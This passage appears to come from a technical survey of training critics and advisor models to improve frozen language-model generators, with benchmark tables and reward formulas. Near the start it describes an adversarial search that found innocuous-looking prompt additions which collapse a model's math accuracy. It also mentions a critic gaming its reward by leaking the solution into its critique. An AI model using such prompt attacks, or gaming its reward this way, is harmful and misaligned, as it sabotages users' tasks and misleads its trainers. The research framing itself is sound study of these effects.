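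Adding a few irrelevant sentences to a prompt can sharply reduce a model's accuracy. Agrawal and colleagues reversed GEPA's objective so that it searched for harmless-looking additions that would make GPT-5 mini fail at competition mathematics. The resulting prompt mixed remarks about honey, the Nile and sleeping dolphins into the usual instructions, and accuracy fell from 76% to 10%. In most cases, the model ended its response by copying the placeholder from the formatting instruction instead of giving an answer. This was a deliberate search for the worst case, but an optimizer that keeps adding advice could cause a milder version of the problem by accident.

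Lessons also go out of date. Halfway through the CL-Bench database task, the developers migrate the database, adding a column with the new electronics prices but leaving the old column in place. A query based on an old note therefore still returns a believable number and no error message. Asawa and colleagues often saw systems keep relying on early assumptions after feedback showed that their answers were wrong.

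The opposite mistake, giving too much weight to the latest result, also occurred. In a sales forecasting task, an agent decided it had overestimated demand for a bed frame in New York and predicted flat sales of about 228 a year. After the next score, it decided it had underestimated demand and predicted growth of 16% a year, up to 580.

ACE's counters would not catch every stale entry. An entry that helped twenty times before a migration and then misled the agent twice would still have a good record. Counting only recent uses would expose the problem sooner, but could also discard a sound lesson after a few unlucky failures. Because the entries are separate, a person can still delete one obsolete fact without changing the rest.

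### Overfitting to the validation set

GEPA tests many prompts on the same validation examples and keeps the one that scores highest, but luck may have inflated that score. Suppose 20 prompts all have a true accuracy of 50% and make independent errors. On 45 problems, the number GEPA used for competition mathematics, the best of them would score about 64% on average. On 300 problems, it would score about 55%. Real prompts tend to fail on the same problems, which makes the inflation smaller.

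The validation examples may also differ from the tasks that come later. GEPA keeps the original prompt in its pool, so the prompt it returns has scored at least as well as the original on validation. But on IFBench with Qwen3-8B, the merged version scored 28.23 in the final test, compared with 36.90 for the original prompt. The test used kinds of instructions that were missing from the validation set, so the search had probably found advice that suited only the kinds it was validated on. The same reasoning applies to the three AppWorld settings where GEPA chose among prompts using 56 validation tasks and ended up scoring below its starting prompt.

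Agrawal and colleagues report that scores dropped less from validation to test with GEPA's instructions than with prompts built from worked examples. The drop can still erase the gain, so the original prompt and the winning one should both be tested on examples that were not used in the search.

Overfitting is harmless when the examples are the tasks that need solving. Agrawal and colleagues used GEPA to write programs for a specialized AMD chip, with the same tasks for training and validation. With up to ten rounds of revision but no GEPA, GPT-4o's programs used an average of 4.25% of the chip's vector capacity. GEPA raised the average to 30.52%. Some of the gain came from technical manuals, which GEPA's feedback could quote. When the agent searched the manuals without GEPA, the average was 16.33%. A single prompt evolved by GEPA, used for all the programs without further access to the manuals,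 reached 26.85%.

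## Training a critic to comment on finished answers

A critic reads the generator's finished answer before commenting, so it can point out a specific error, such as a program that returns its result in the wrong units. Standing instructions are the same for every task and can only remind the generator to check its units. Untrained critics often help little. For example, Qwen2.5-Coder's comments on its own programs raised its CodeContests score by only half a point. Training a better critic requires a way to score critiques, but a comment that sounds sensible may still be useless. Developers therefore usually give the critique to the frozen generator and score the revised answer.

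### The reward and its gradient

As before, Qθ is the critic, π is the generator, and c is a critique of first answer y₀ to problem x. Let R(y) be 1 if the evaluator accepts revision y and 0 if it does not. The value of a critique is the chance that the revision is right:

V(c) = Σ_y π(y | x, y₀, c) R(y)

Training maximizes the average value of the critiques that the critic writes:

J(θ) = Σ_c Qθ(c | x, y₀) V(c)

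The critic's weights θ appear in Qθ but not in V(c), so the gradient is

∇J = Σ_c V(c) ∇Qθ(c | x, y₀)

Nobody can sum over every possible critique. But ∇Qθ equals Qθ ∇log Qθ, which turns the sum into an average over critiques sampled from the critic:

∇J = E[ V(c) ∇log Qθ(c | x, y₀) ]

The trainer can estimate V(c) from a single revision, because R(y) equals V(c) on average.

That estimate is noisy. Suppose one critique leads to a correct revision 60% of the time and another 40% of the time. With one revision each, the better critique wins 36% of the comparisons, loses 16% and ties the rest. A critic can also earn the reward by writing the solution into the critique, a loophole that a later section discusses.

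### RL4F: a small critic for GPT-3

Akyürek and colleagues built the first full version of this method in 2023. Their critic was T5-large, with 770 million weights, and their generator was a version of GPT-3 with 175 billion. They first trained the critic to imitate example critiques, then trained it with PPO on the results of GPT-3's revisions. The three tasks were planning everyday activities, summarizing one aspect of a passage, and sorting words alphabetically. People wrote the example critiques for planning (253 training examples) and summarizing (14,230), and a program generated 40,000 for sorting.

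The reward for sorting was one minus an error rate, which is the number of word edits needed to correct the revised list divided by the length of the revised list or the right answer, whichever is longer. If the right answer is "book, greek, house, mug" and the revision omits "mug", one edit out of four words gives a reward of 0.75. Plans and summaries have no single right answer, so their reward was the average of three ROUGE scores. These measure how many words and word pairs the revision shares with a human-written reference, and how long a sequence of words appears in both in the same order. ROUGE takes little compute, but it rewards matching the reference's wording as well as its content.

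The table shows the average of the three ROUGE scores for plans and summaries, and the share of perfectly sorted lists:

| Feedback given to GPT-3 | Plans | Summaries | Sorting |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Improve the answer" | 10.7 | 50.4 | 65.9% |
| Critic after supervised training | 12.8 | 50.1 | 38.9% |
| Critic after reinforcement learning | 14.8 | 52.0 | 66.1% |
| Reference critiques | 28.9 | 54.8 | 75.9% |

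The paper reports relative gains of up to 10% over other sources of critiques, though by average ROUGE the gain on plans was about 15% over the supervised critic. On sorting, GPT-3 got 63.7% of the lists right without any feedback, and the supervised critic lowered that figure sharply. The critic had been trained on errors that a program inserted into sorted lists, and these differed from the errors GPT-3 made. Reinforcement learning reversed the drop, but the final critic beat the plain request to improve by only two lists in a thousand. Over repeated rounds, the critic corrected up to seven more lists, while the plain request corrected no more and sometimes scrambled a list that was already sorted.

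The reference critiques show how much room for improvement remained, especially on plans. They also show that GPT-3 could make use of a good critique, which the method requires, although smaller versions could not.

### CTRL: learning from test results

Xie and colleagues applied the idea to programming in February 2025, where unit tests replace the similarity score. Their method, CTRL, has six steps:

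1. Collect problems that come with tests. They started from 26,443 competition problems and kept 18,820 after removing faulty ones and any that overlapped with their benchmarks.
2. Have the generator, Qwen2.5-Coder with 32 billion weights, write a program for each problem, and run the tests.
3. Turn the result into a hint. If the program fails some tests, the hint gives an input, the expected output and the actual output. If it crashes, the hint quotes the error and the code responsible. If it passes everything, the hint recommends brief praise, and if it fails everything, a fresh start.
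4. Ask the same model for a critique with the hint in its prompt, and discard any critique that mentions the hint.
5. Train a copy of the model to write these critiques from the problem and the program alone. This copy is the critic.
6. Continue with GRPO. For each problem, the generator writes four programs, the critic writes eight critiques of each program, and the generator makes one revision per critique. A critique earns 1 if the revision passes all the tests.

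Qwen2.5-Coder criticizes its programs well when the hints show it the test results, so its criticisms are good examples for the critic to imitate. Removing the hints in step 5 makes the critic find the errors by reading the code, as it will have to after training. In one example, the task was to check that every odd position in a list holds an odd number. The program also required even numbers at the even positions, and the trained critic identified this as an extra requirement.

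On CodeContests, supervised training alone did not raise the score above that of the untrained generator's critiques:

| Source of critiques | Programs solved | Fix rate | Break rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No critique | 7.88% | – | – |
| Untrained generator | 8.36% | 2.5% | 23% |
| Critic after supervised training | 8.36% | 3.8% | 38% |
| Critic after reinforcement learning | 11.76% | 5.1% | 11% |
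| The same critic, three rounds | 15.15% | 8.8% | 11% |

The rates are calculated as before, and those in the last row compare the first program with the third revision. The break rates are again imprecise. Still, reinforcement learning raised the score by 3.4 points over supervised training. About 2.2 of those points came from breaking fewer right programs, and the rest came from fixing more wrong ones.

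CTRL's critiques also led to larger changes in the code. On a scale from 0 to 1, the revised programs' average similarity to the originals was 0.31 after CTRL's critiques and 0.48 after the generator's own. On LiveCodeBench, a set of recent programming problems, more programs passed after revision with CTRL than on the first attempt, but the share that ran out of time rose from 10.5% to 16.6%.

### Why better judgment did not produce better revisions

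Supervised training did teach the critic to judge programs, raising its F1 score from 61.19 to 68.55. Reinforcement learning added only half a point more. F1 combines the share of a critic's verdicts of one kind that are right with the share of such cases that it catches. Xie and colleagues averaged F1 over passing and failing programs, but after supervised training the critic scored 95.54 on one class and only 41.26 on the other. It could therefore have a respectable average and still break more than a third of the correct programs.

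The training data also made verdicts easier to learn than advice. A verdict is only one word, and it was correct in every example because it came from the tests. Good advice requires finding the particular fault, and the original critiques were written with the help of a hint that the critic no longer receives. The critic can imitate the style of that advice, including its confidence, without being able to find the fault. Supervised training rewards this imitation whether or not it would help the generator correct its answer.

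Tang, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *RefCritic*, found the same gap in mathematics. They trained two models with 14 billion weights on about 10,000 critiques from a larger reasoning model, keeping only critiques with correct verdicts. On AIME25, a 2025 competition, training raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-14B's verdicts from 51.8% to 80.6%, but revision with its critiques raised the score only from 14.4% to 15.0%. The other model's verdicts also became more accurate (78.9%, up from 71.5%), but revisions using the critiques of this reasoning model scored slightly lower than before training. When Tang and colleagues read the critiques, they often found a correct verdict based on faulty reasoning, followed by vague suggestions or a restatement of the problem.

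### Training judgment first

Tang and colleagues therefore continued with GRPO and two rewards. The critic receives one point for a correct verdict. If it rejects a wrong answer, it also receives the fraction of eight revisions that are correct. Because generating the revisions takes a lot of compute, they used only the verdict reward for the first 600 steps and added the revision reward for the last 300.

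The scores below are for Qwen2.5-14B on three sets of competition problems. The generator revised only the answers that the critic rejected.

| Critic's training | AIME25 | AIME24 | Olympiad |
|---|---|---|---|
| No critic | 14.4% | 13.7% | 45.8% |
| Supervised only | 15.0% | 15.2% | 46.6% |
| Then verdict reward | 18.5% | 19.1% | 51.4% |
| Then more of the verdict reward | 19.6% | 21.7% | 53.6% |
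| Or then both rewards | 21.2% | 23.0% | 55.7% |

The last two rows start from the same critic, and the revision reward accounts for the 1.3 to 2.1 point difference between them. Training the critic to judge answers brought a larger gain, even though that training did not reward useful advice. For the reasoning model, adding the revision reward raised the AIME25 score by 1.2 points and slightly lowered the other two scores. These results support including the revision reward, but they also suggest that much of a trained critic's benefit comes from choosing which answers to revise.

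Xi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Critique-RL*, examined what goes wrong when the revision is the only source of reward. They trained critics for a model with 3 billion weights on GSM8K and tried three versions of the reward:

| First answer → revision | Revision is right | Change in correctness | Emphasis on fixes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong → right | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Right → right | 1 | 0 | 0.2 |
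| Right → wrong | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| Wrong → wrong | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Critics rewarded for correct revisions or for changes in correctness were cautious. They led to fewer right answers being made wrong, but fixed few wrong ones. Critics whose reward emphasized fixes were aggressive, fixing more wrong answers but causing too many right ones to be made wrong. Each critic became better at recognizing either right answers or wrong ones, and worse at recognizing the other.

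The similar results from the first two versions make sense. Their rewards differ only by R(y₀), which is the same for every critique of a given answer, so subtracting the average reward across those critiques removes the difference. GRPO would also cancel the factor of 0.2 in the third version, because it divides by the group's standard deviation. Xi and colleagues based their method on RLOO, which subtracts a baseline but does not divide, so the smaller reward still has an effect. Changing the numbers in the reward may therefore do less than a developer expects.

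The critic's caution probably reflects the data. The generator answered about two thirds of GSM8K correctly, and the critique "the answer is correct" reliably preserves a right answer. Critiques that fix wrong answers are harder to find by sampling, so training reinforces them less often.

Critique-RL addresses this with two stages. The first rewards only correct verdicts, which requires an answer key but no revisions. The second rewards right revisions, keeps a smaller reward for correct verdicts, and penalizes the critic for drifting from the first-stage version. With critic and generator both based on Qwen2.5-7B, the scores after revision were:

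| Critic | MATH | GSM8K | AQuA | Correct verdicts on MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.7% | 75.7% | 63.4% | – |
| Supervised | 51.8% | 78.8% | 59.4% | 67.6% |
| CTRL | 53.9% | 81.4% | 65.0% | 71.4% |
| Critique-RL | 58.4% | 87.7% | 65.7% | 85.2% |

The results in the CTRL row come from Xi and colleagues' own run of that method on mathematics. They froze the generator only while training the critic. They had already trained the generator on 21,973 worked solutions and 12,000 examples of revision, so a model available only through an interface, without this training, might follow the critiques less well.

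The order of the stages mattered less than the presence of a verdict reward. In the 3-billion-weight version, the full method scored 48.6% on MATH, and skipping the first stage lowered the score by one point. Keeping the first stage but removing the verdict reward and the drift penalty from the second lowered it by 1.3 points. Stopping after the first stage lowered it by 2.7 points.

### Tasks without an answer key

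Stories and research reports have no unit tests, so another model has to judge the revision. In *Training Language Model to Critique for Better Refinement*, Yu, Xiang and colleagues (2025) defined a critique's utility as the share of revisions that a judge rates above the original answer, with a tie counting as half. The generator made five revisions per critique. The judge, a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model, compared each revision with the original in both orders, because judges can be biased toward whichever answer comes first.

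The critic then trained on this fixed collection of scored critiques. If p is the critic before training, the method adjusts θ so that

log [pθ(c) / p(c)] ≈ utility(c)/β − log Z

where β controls how far the critic may move and log Z is a constant for each first answer. The constant acts as a threshold. Training makes critiques above it more likely and those below it less likely, in proportion to the distance.

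Yu and colleagues tested critics on conversation, summaries, questions, mathematics and code, with GPT-4 as the judge. Revisions guided by an untrained Llama-3 critic with 8 billion weights had an average utility of 75.8%. Training that critic on utility raised the figure to 84.3%, while training it on the judge's direct opinion of which critique was better lowered it from 75.8% to 72.9%. An untrained critic with 70 billion weights reached 82.2%. The generators, all Llama models, stayed fully frozen on these open-ended tasks.

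A generator might improve an answer without a critique, so a better revision does not prove that the critique helped. In *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation*, Kim, Khalifa and colleagues (2026) also found that a critique can be too hard for the generator to follow. In one example, Qwen3-8B was revising a martial-arts story. A critic of the same size suggested adding a rival and strengthening the mentor's role, and the generator made most of the changes. A critic with 32 billion weights proposed coordinated changes to the symbolism, motives, climax, ending and dialogue. A judge rated this critique higher, but the generator carried out only isolated parts of it. Across 1,000 writing tasks, the larger critic's comments received higher ratings on average, but Qwen3-8B followed them less closely and its stories improved only slightly more.

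Kim and colleagues therefore had the judge read the instruction, the first answer, the critique and the revision together. The judge rates whether the critique identifies a real weakness, whether the generator followed it, whether that aspect improved, and whether both texts stayed faithful to the instruction. It then gives an overall score from 1 to 10, which serves as the GRPO reward. The critic learns to give advice that suits one generator.

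The full method also trains the generator. After each round of critic training, the generator learns to prefer its successful revisions to its first answers, and the critic then adapts to the changed generator. Before any of this generator training, however, Kim and colleagues measured how much each kind of feedback helped the frozen Qwen3-8B on WritingBench, where its first answers scored 72.33:

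| Feedback | Score after revision | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| None, just a request to improve | 73.30 | +0.97 |
| The same general advice for every answer | 73.34 | +1.01 |
| Trained critic's comment on a different answer | 72.88 | +0.55 |
| Untrained critic with 120 billion weights | 73.82 | +1.49 |
| Critic trained on critique quality alone | 74.23 | +1.90 |
| Critic trained on revision quality alone | 74.44 | +2.11 |
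| Critic trained on the combined score | 75.11 | +2.78 |

About a third of the final gain would have come from a second pass without any critique. Comments taken from other answers did worse than no comments, so the rest of the gain depended on critiques that addressed the answer being revised. A critic trained on revision quality alone provided most of the benefit over a plain second pass, and the more elaborate score added 0.67 points. Training the generator as well raised its unaided first answers to 76.72, but the generator was then no longer frozen.

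### Weak critics for stronger generators

If a critic had to be as capable as the generator, nobody could train one for the strongest models. Several experiments suggest that it can be weaker, although the gains are uneven. Xie and colleagues trained CTRL only on Qwen2.5-Coder's programs and then used it with GPT-4o, which was a stronger programmer on CodeContests:

| Critic for GPT-4o, one round | CodeContests | LiveCodeBench | MBPP+ |
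|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.61% | 32.32% | 77.67% |
| Untrained Qwen2.5-Coder | 20.24% | 35.36% | 76.67% |
| GPT-4o itself | 20.97% | 34.82% | 77.41% |
| CTRL | 23.03% | 33.39% | 77.83% |

After five rounds, CTRL raised the CodeContests score to 25.45%, while GPT-4o's own critiques left it at 20.61%. But on LiveCodeBench, CTRL's trained critic helped less than the untrained model it came from. After one round, the trained critic beat GPT-4o's self-critique by an average of about a third of a percentage point across the three benchmarks.

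Xi and colleagues also paired their 7-billion-parameter critic with a generator ten times larger. Accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 79.1% to 80.3%, whereas the smaller generator had gained more than 12 points on MATH. On TheoremQA, which asks university-level questions, accuracy rose from 21.4% to 23.5%. The other trained critics in that test raised accuracy by less than half a point on either benchmark.

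Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SCOPE*, trained a critic with 7 billion weights for a frozen Qwen3-Coder with 30 billion. They started from a model built to write formal mathematical proofs, because such models are trained to break a problem into smaller goals. The critic lists what the program must do, compares the program with that list, and names the boundary cases to check. They first trained it on 528 supervised examples, then used GRPO to reward well-formed critiques and revisions that passed the tests. On LiveCodeBench, the coder solved 20.6% of problems alone, 36.6% with Reflexion and 39.4% with the trained critic. On the hard part of BigCodeBench, the corresponding scores were 34.5%, 36.5% and 42.6%. Reflexion achieved most of the critic's gain on LiveCodeBench, but not on BigCodeBench.

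Even an untrained weak critic can help. In *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners*, Jin, Li and colleagues (2026) had Phi-4-mini, with 3.8 billion weights, comment on answers from the 14-billion-weight Phi-4. The larger model's score on IFEval, which tests precise instructions, rose from 61.6% to 72.1%. On GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 difficult science questions, it answered only about three more correctly. On 60 competition problems, comments from Qwen3-1.7B helped Qwen3-8B solve two more, although the smaller model could solve only 40% of the 60 by itself. Jin and colleagues argue that a critic need not know the answer if it can point in a useful direction, such as toward a missing condition. The experiment did not test asking the larger model to revise without comments, so some of the gain may come from having a second attempt.

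It also showed that a misleading critique can do harm. With four attempts at each GPQA question and no critiques, at least one attempt was right on 74.8% of questions. This fell to 72.2% when all four attempts received the same randomly chosen critique, and to 68.2% when they received one chosen because it had turned a right answer wrong. Sharing a single critique therefore accounts for 2.6 points of the drop, and the misleading advice accounts for the other 4.0.

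### What training a critic costs

The supervised start is the cheaper part. It needs a few hundred to several thousand example critiques, which a stronger model can write, or the generator itself can write with the help of test results. The verdict reward needs problems with known answers, but no revisions. The revision reward is expensive because the generator has to respond to every sampled critique. The published settings imply roughly these totals for one critic:

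| Method | What scores the revision | Revisions during training |
|---|---|---|
| Xie and colleagues | Unit tests | 1.2 million |
| Tang and colleagues | Answer key | Up to 2.5 million |
| Yu and colleagues | Judge, 72 billion weights | 160,000, each judged twice |
| Kim and colleagues | Judge, 120 billion weights | 24,000 per pass through the data |

This takes computing time if the generator runs on the developer's own machines, and costs money if a provider hosts it. If each revision took 500 tokens and the provider charged $10 per million output tokens, 1.2 million revisions would cost $6,000, not counting input. The provider's terms and rate limits would also have to allow that many requests.

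Reinforcement learning can also lengthen a critic's critiques, which then take more compute to generate. Critiques from Tang and colleagues' Qwen critic grew from about 500 tokens to 3,500, and those from their reasoning critic grew from 3,000 to 8,000.

A developer can save money by training the critic with a cheaper generator and then using it with the expensive one, as Xie and colleagues did with GPT-4o, but the critic may then help the expensive generator less. Kim and colleagues trained three critics, each with a different generator, and used each critic's advice to train Qwen3-8B. The critic trained with Qwen3-8B itself produced a gain of 3.63 points on WritingBench. The critics trained with the smaller Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.2-3B produced gains of 2.75 and 2.29 points, or 76% and 63% as much.

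## Training advisors for agents that act over many steps

An agent may take dozens of actions before anyone can score its work. Comments on the finished result can come too late, because by then the agent may have refunded the wrong order or run out of steps. An advisor is a critic that gives guidance before or during an attempt. It is trained as before, by sampling several pieces of advice, letting the frozen generator continue with each, and reinforcing the advice that led to success. This is harder when the generator acts in an environment, such as a website, a customer database or a folder of code.

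### What changes when the generator acts

As with finished answers, the generator drops out of the advisor's gradient, so the trainer doesn't need access to the generator's weights. The environment's replies also drop out, so the trainer doesn't need a model of the environment.

The reward is a poorer guide, though, because it arrives many steps after the advice. If an advisor comments at steps 5, 10 and 15 and the task succeeds, all three comments receive the same reward, even if the agent ignored the second. Events before the advice also add noise. Suppose agents succeed 80% of the time after a good first search and 10% of the time after a bad one. If advice raises the success rate by 10 percentage points, that benefit is hard to detect unless all the advice being compared follows the same first search.

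To compare different pieces of advice from the same point in a task, the trainer must return the environment to that point. If the agent only searches a fixed collection of documents, the trainer can replay its earlier queries. Polezhaev and colleagues point out that a programming task may need copies of the files and running processes, and that tools connected to outside services make restoration even harder. The trainer cannot undo an email sent to a real customer, for example.

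The developer also has to choose when the advisor gives its advice. The advisor has little evidence early in the task, but if it waits, the agent may already have made an irreversible mistake.

### Between attempts and between tasks

The simplest approach is to wait until an attempt has failed before advising the agent, as Reflexion does. Its reflections came from a model that was not trained for the task, and many were poor. In *Retroformer*, Yao, Heinecke and colleagues (2023) trained the model that writes the reflections. They used GPT-3 or GPT-4 as the agent and LongChat, an open model with 7 billion weights, to write the reflections. To LongChat they added an adapter with at most 2.25 million trainable weights.

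If attempt i scores Gᵢ and the next attempt scores Gᵢ₊₁, the reflection written between them earns

r = Gᵢ₊₁ − Gᵢ

The agent ran at zero temperature, so most of the change between attempts should come from the reflection. Where possible, nearly right answers earned partial credit, so the reward could distinguish between reflections even when the second attempt also failed. Yao and colleagues trained the advisor with PPO. They also trained a reward model to predict the reward, and used it at test time to choose the best of several draft reflections.

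The table shows the share of tasks that GPT-3 solved, using the larger of two adapters:

| Task | No retry | Reflexion, 1 retry | Retroformer, 1 retry | Reflexion, 4 retries | Retroformer, 4 retries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotPotQA | 34% | 42% | 48% | 50% | 54% |
| ALFWorld | 62.7% | 76.9% | 97.8% | 84.3% | 100% |
| WebShop | 33% | 35% | 34% | 35% | 36% |

The gain on ALFWorld is large, and nearly all of it came with the first retry. On HotPotQA, the final lead over Reflexion is four questions in 100, or two with GPT-4, which could be due to chance. Results on WebShop hardly changed. Some of the gains may come from choosing among several drafts, which Reflexion did not do.

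One HotPotQA question asks which Teen Titans spinoff series features the actress who voiced a certain video-game character. The agent found the actress but answered "Teen Titans and Teen Titans Go!", and only the second is a spinoff. An untrained writer recommended mostly the same searches. The trained writer focused its reflection on the spinoff series but wrongly wrote that the agent had found only the video game.

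Retroformer depends on a second attempt at the same task. *Training Language Agents to Learn from Experience* (Shalev, Ding and Jamnik, 2026) trained a reflector to prepare the agent for tasks it has not yet seen. The reflector reads three or five attempts and rewrites the agent's standing instructions. The agent then uses them on new tasks of the same type, with one attempt at each. GEPA also rewrites instructions after reading failures, but the model doing the rewriting stays frozen.

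During training, Shalev and colleagues replayed the tasks that the reflector had just read about. GRPO compared eight candidate prompts by the agent's average success on those tasks. This reward could favor prompts that fit only the replayed tasks, so the researchers instructed the reflector to write a prompt that would help in future episodes. The final test used task types absent from training, so the reflector could not rely on memorizing a good prompt for each type.

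The agent and the reflector were both Qwen2.5-7B. On ALFWorld tasks that involve cooling an object, the agent succeeded 13.3% of the time with its initial prompt, 42.4% with prompts from an untrained reflector and 49.2% with prompts from a trained one. Most of the improvement there came without training the reflector. On tasks with two objects to move, the corresponding rates were 27.7%, 34.6% and 42.5%. The scores for both reflectors, but not for the initial prompt, are somewhat inflated, because each run produced ten prompts and the reported score is the best one's on the same tasks used to choose it.

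Shalev and colleagues also trained reflectors on MiniHack, a set of small grid-world games, and tested them on ALFWorld. A reflector that read five attempts at a time beat the untrained one on four of the six types of task. It raised success on heating tasks, for example, from 21.9% to 40.6%. A reflector that read three attempts at a time did worse than the untrained one on all six types, probably because with only three difficult tasks to replay, all eight prompts often score zero and the group gives GRPO no training signal.

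### Before the answer, after a draft, or every few steps

*How to Train Your Advisor* (Asawa, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) introduced Advisor Models, a method that gives the generator advice during the task. It uses GRPO to train a small Qwen model as the advisor, with the generator's final score as the reward. The advice can come before the generator starts, after its first draft, or at regular intervals.

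For one task, the generator reads a person's tax profile and the filing instructions, and works out the amount owed or refunded. The advisor comments on a first draft. Asawa and colleagues trained it with GPT-4.1 mini and then used it with GPT-5.2:

| Generator | Alone | Untrained advisor | GEPA | Trained advisor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 64.8% | 52.0% | 58.4% | 76.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 67.2% | – | – | 85.6% |

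The untrained advisor made GPT-4.1 mini worse, so the benefit came from the training, not the extra round. GPT-5.2 gained 18.4 points without taking part in the training, which kept the cost down. Asawa and colleagues estimate that training directly with a frontier model on 200 examples would take 32,000 calls and cost thousands of dollars. But the tax test has only 25 problems, all from the easiest level, so the gain could be quite different on a wider range of returns.

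GEPA could query the reward as many times as the advisor's training could. Its score is odd because GEPA keeps the original prompt in its pool and should rarely finish far below its starting point. It may have overfitted to the 75 training problems, or started its search from the draft-and-revise procedure, which was already hurting performance.

Fixed prompts have a clearer disadvantage when the right advice varies by input. In another experiment, the generator wrote reviews for named readers, each with a hidden preferred length. For a reader who wanted ten words, the advisor recommended 500 to 600 before training and eight to ten afterward. The average reward with the trained advisor reached 0.94 out of 1, while GEPA, which optimizes a fixed prompt, barely improved on the generator alone.

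With 100 readers, the generator scored 0.62 alone, 0.63 with a prompt that listed every reader's preference, and 0.85 with the advisor. The generator evidently had trouble using the list. If the preferences were known, a program could insert the relevant one into the prompt, so the advisor is useful mainly when only the scores are available.

An advisor helps less when the generator already has the information in its advice. GPT-4o mini scored 33.1 when translating Kalamang, a language with very few written sources, on a measure of overlap with a reference translation. The trained advisor raised this score to 45.8, while GEPA produced a score of 33.0. GPT-5 started at 46.2, and the same advisor raised its score only to 47.8. On MATH-500, an advisor trained for that task did not significantly improve GPT-4o mini's results.

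For software repair, the advisor commented every five steps, with the aim of making the agent faster. An unresolved bug earned 0, and a resolved one earned

0.5 + 0.5 × (40 − steps)/40

A repair in 10 steps therefore earns 0.875 and one in 30 steps earns 0.625. This reward discourages the advisor from hurrying the agent into failure, as it did before training. The untrained advisor cut Gemini 2.5 Flash's average from 19.1 steps to 13.7, but the share of bugs resolved fell from 61.2% to 52.6%. With the trained advisor, the agent averaged 14.4 steps and again resolved 61.2%. The trained advisor also cut Gemini 3 Pro's average by 17%, from 31.7 steps to 26.3, without reducing the share resolved.

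All the bugs came from one Python library, so the advisor may have learned its layout. Its advice also became more practical. Before training, it responded to one bug with a four-part plan that included a guessed fix. After training, it gave a single command to search the code for the relevant word.

An advisor can't damage the generator's other abilities the way fine-tuning can, but irrelevant advice could still distract the generator. Asawa and colleagues tested this by having advisors trained for review lengths and for personalized math explanations advise GPT-4o mini on ordinary MATH-500 problems. Accuracy stayed about the same. A review-length advisor also didn't measurably harm the newer GPT-5's performance in mathematics, translation or predicting program output.

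### Imitating a stronger advisor

Learning from outcomes takes a lot of compute when each attempt can last 150 steps. *Steer, Don't Solve* (Gandhi, Xie and colleagues, 2026) avoided this by training small advisors to imitate Claude Opus 4.6. Frozen coding agents worked on 500 training tasks, and Opus commented every five steps. In each comment, Opus checked for 12 kinds of error, such as repeating a step or misunderstanding the problem, and ended with a sentence or two of general guidance. It was instructed not to include commands or code.

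Gandhi and colleagues then trained Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters to write the same comments. They kept comments whether or not the agent went on to succeed, so they did not need to restore the environment or assign credit for the outcome, but this stage did not test whether the advice helped.

After imitation training, the small advisor was better at naming errors than at giving advice. In a sample of 132 points, another model judged 67% of Opus's comments both correct and specific, compared with 29% of the small advisor's. Most of the small advisor's other comments were broadly right but too vague. A second stage addressed this with direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model to prefer the better of two texts. The 4-billion-weight advisor wrote ten comments at each point, and Opus picked the best and worst based on correctness and clarity.

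The test was SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real bug reports from Python projects. The table shows the share of bugs that each agent resolved:

| Agent | No advisor | Untrained 4B | 4B, imitation | 4B, imitation and DPO | 8B, imitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 8.8% | 10.2% | 11.4% | 14.4% | 13.8% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 20.0% | 20.2% | 24.2% | 26.2% | 25.2% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 3.0% | 6.8% | 9.8% | 14.8% | 13.0% |
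| GLM-4.7-Flash | 21.6% | 29.8% | 35.2% | 35.8% | 37.6% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 20.4% | 16.8% | 31.2% | 34.8% | 31.4% |
| o3-mini | 19.0% | 20.4% | 27.6% | 28.2% | 29.4% |

With the better of its trained advisors, each agent gained between 5.6 and 16.0 points, and all six gains are statistically significant. Some of the improvement may come simply from agents submitting their work more often. After step 100, the advisor had instructions to recommend submitting any useful work. GLM-4.7-Flash submitted a patch in only 36% of its attempts without an advisor, compared with about 80% with the advisors. The experiment had no condition in which the agent received only a reminder to submit. More frequent submission can't explain the results for GPT-OSS-120B and o3-mini, which submitted at least 95% of the time without help and still gained 14.4 and 10.4 points.

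The advice worked best when it moved the agent to a different approach. In one case, an agent kept using a text-editing command that inserted another copy of the same function each time. The advisor identified the repetition and the unsuitable tool, and its advice was to rewrite the file another way. Ten steps later, the agent submitted a correct patch. Better choices can also save money. With the 8-billion-weight advisor, Qwen3-Next-80B needed fewer steps, and the average cost per bug fell from $0.08 to $0.03, including the advisor's cost.

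Opus was still a much better advisor than its imitators. It raised Qwen3-32B to 26.8% with general guidance, and to 40.6% when it could recommend specific code, partly because the agent copied that code. A small advisor is less likely to write correct code. When Gandhi and colleagues trained 8-billion-parameter advisors on the detailed comments instead of the general ones, the two Qwen agents resolved only six and three fewer bugs out of 500.

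The advisors had trained only on Python. On 300 bugs in other programming languages, the 8-billion-parameter advisor raised the share fixed by Qwen3-Next-80B from 9.7% to 11.7% and by Qwen3-32B from 1.3% to 3.3%, or six more bugs for each model.

### Branching from the middle of a task

The method of Polezhaev and colleagues, Caddie, learns from outcomes but compares advice given at the same moment. A training round works as follows:

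1. The frozen agent starts a task, and the program picks a step at random, usually from the first ten.
2. At that step, the critic writes 16 critiques of the attempt so far, each with an analysis and advice.
3. The program makes 16 copies of the situation and adds one critique to each.
4. The agent continues each copy to the end, and each critique earns 1 for success and 0 for failure.
5. A variant of GRPO makes the successful critiques more likely. It discards groups in which every critique earned the same reward and samples others to replace them.

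All 16 copies share the same beginning, so differences in reward come from the critiques or from chance in the later steps. The method doesn't require example critiques, a stronger teacher or labels for individual steps. When the system is in use, the agent decides when to ask for advice, up to three times per task.

The agent and critic both started as Qwen3-4B. MuSiQue questions require combining two to four facts. The agent searched either 20 supplied passages or Wikipedia, and Polezhaev and colleagues trained a separate critic for each setting and another for ALFWorld:

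| Critic | MuSiQue, supplied passages | MuSiQue, Wikipedia | ALFWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21.56% | 10.38% | 23.79% |
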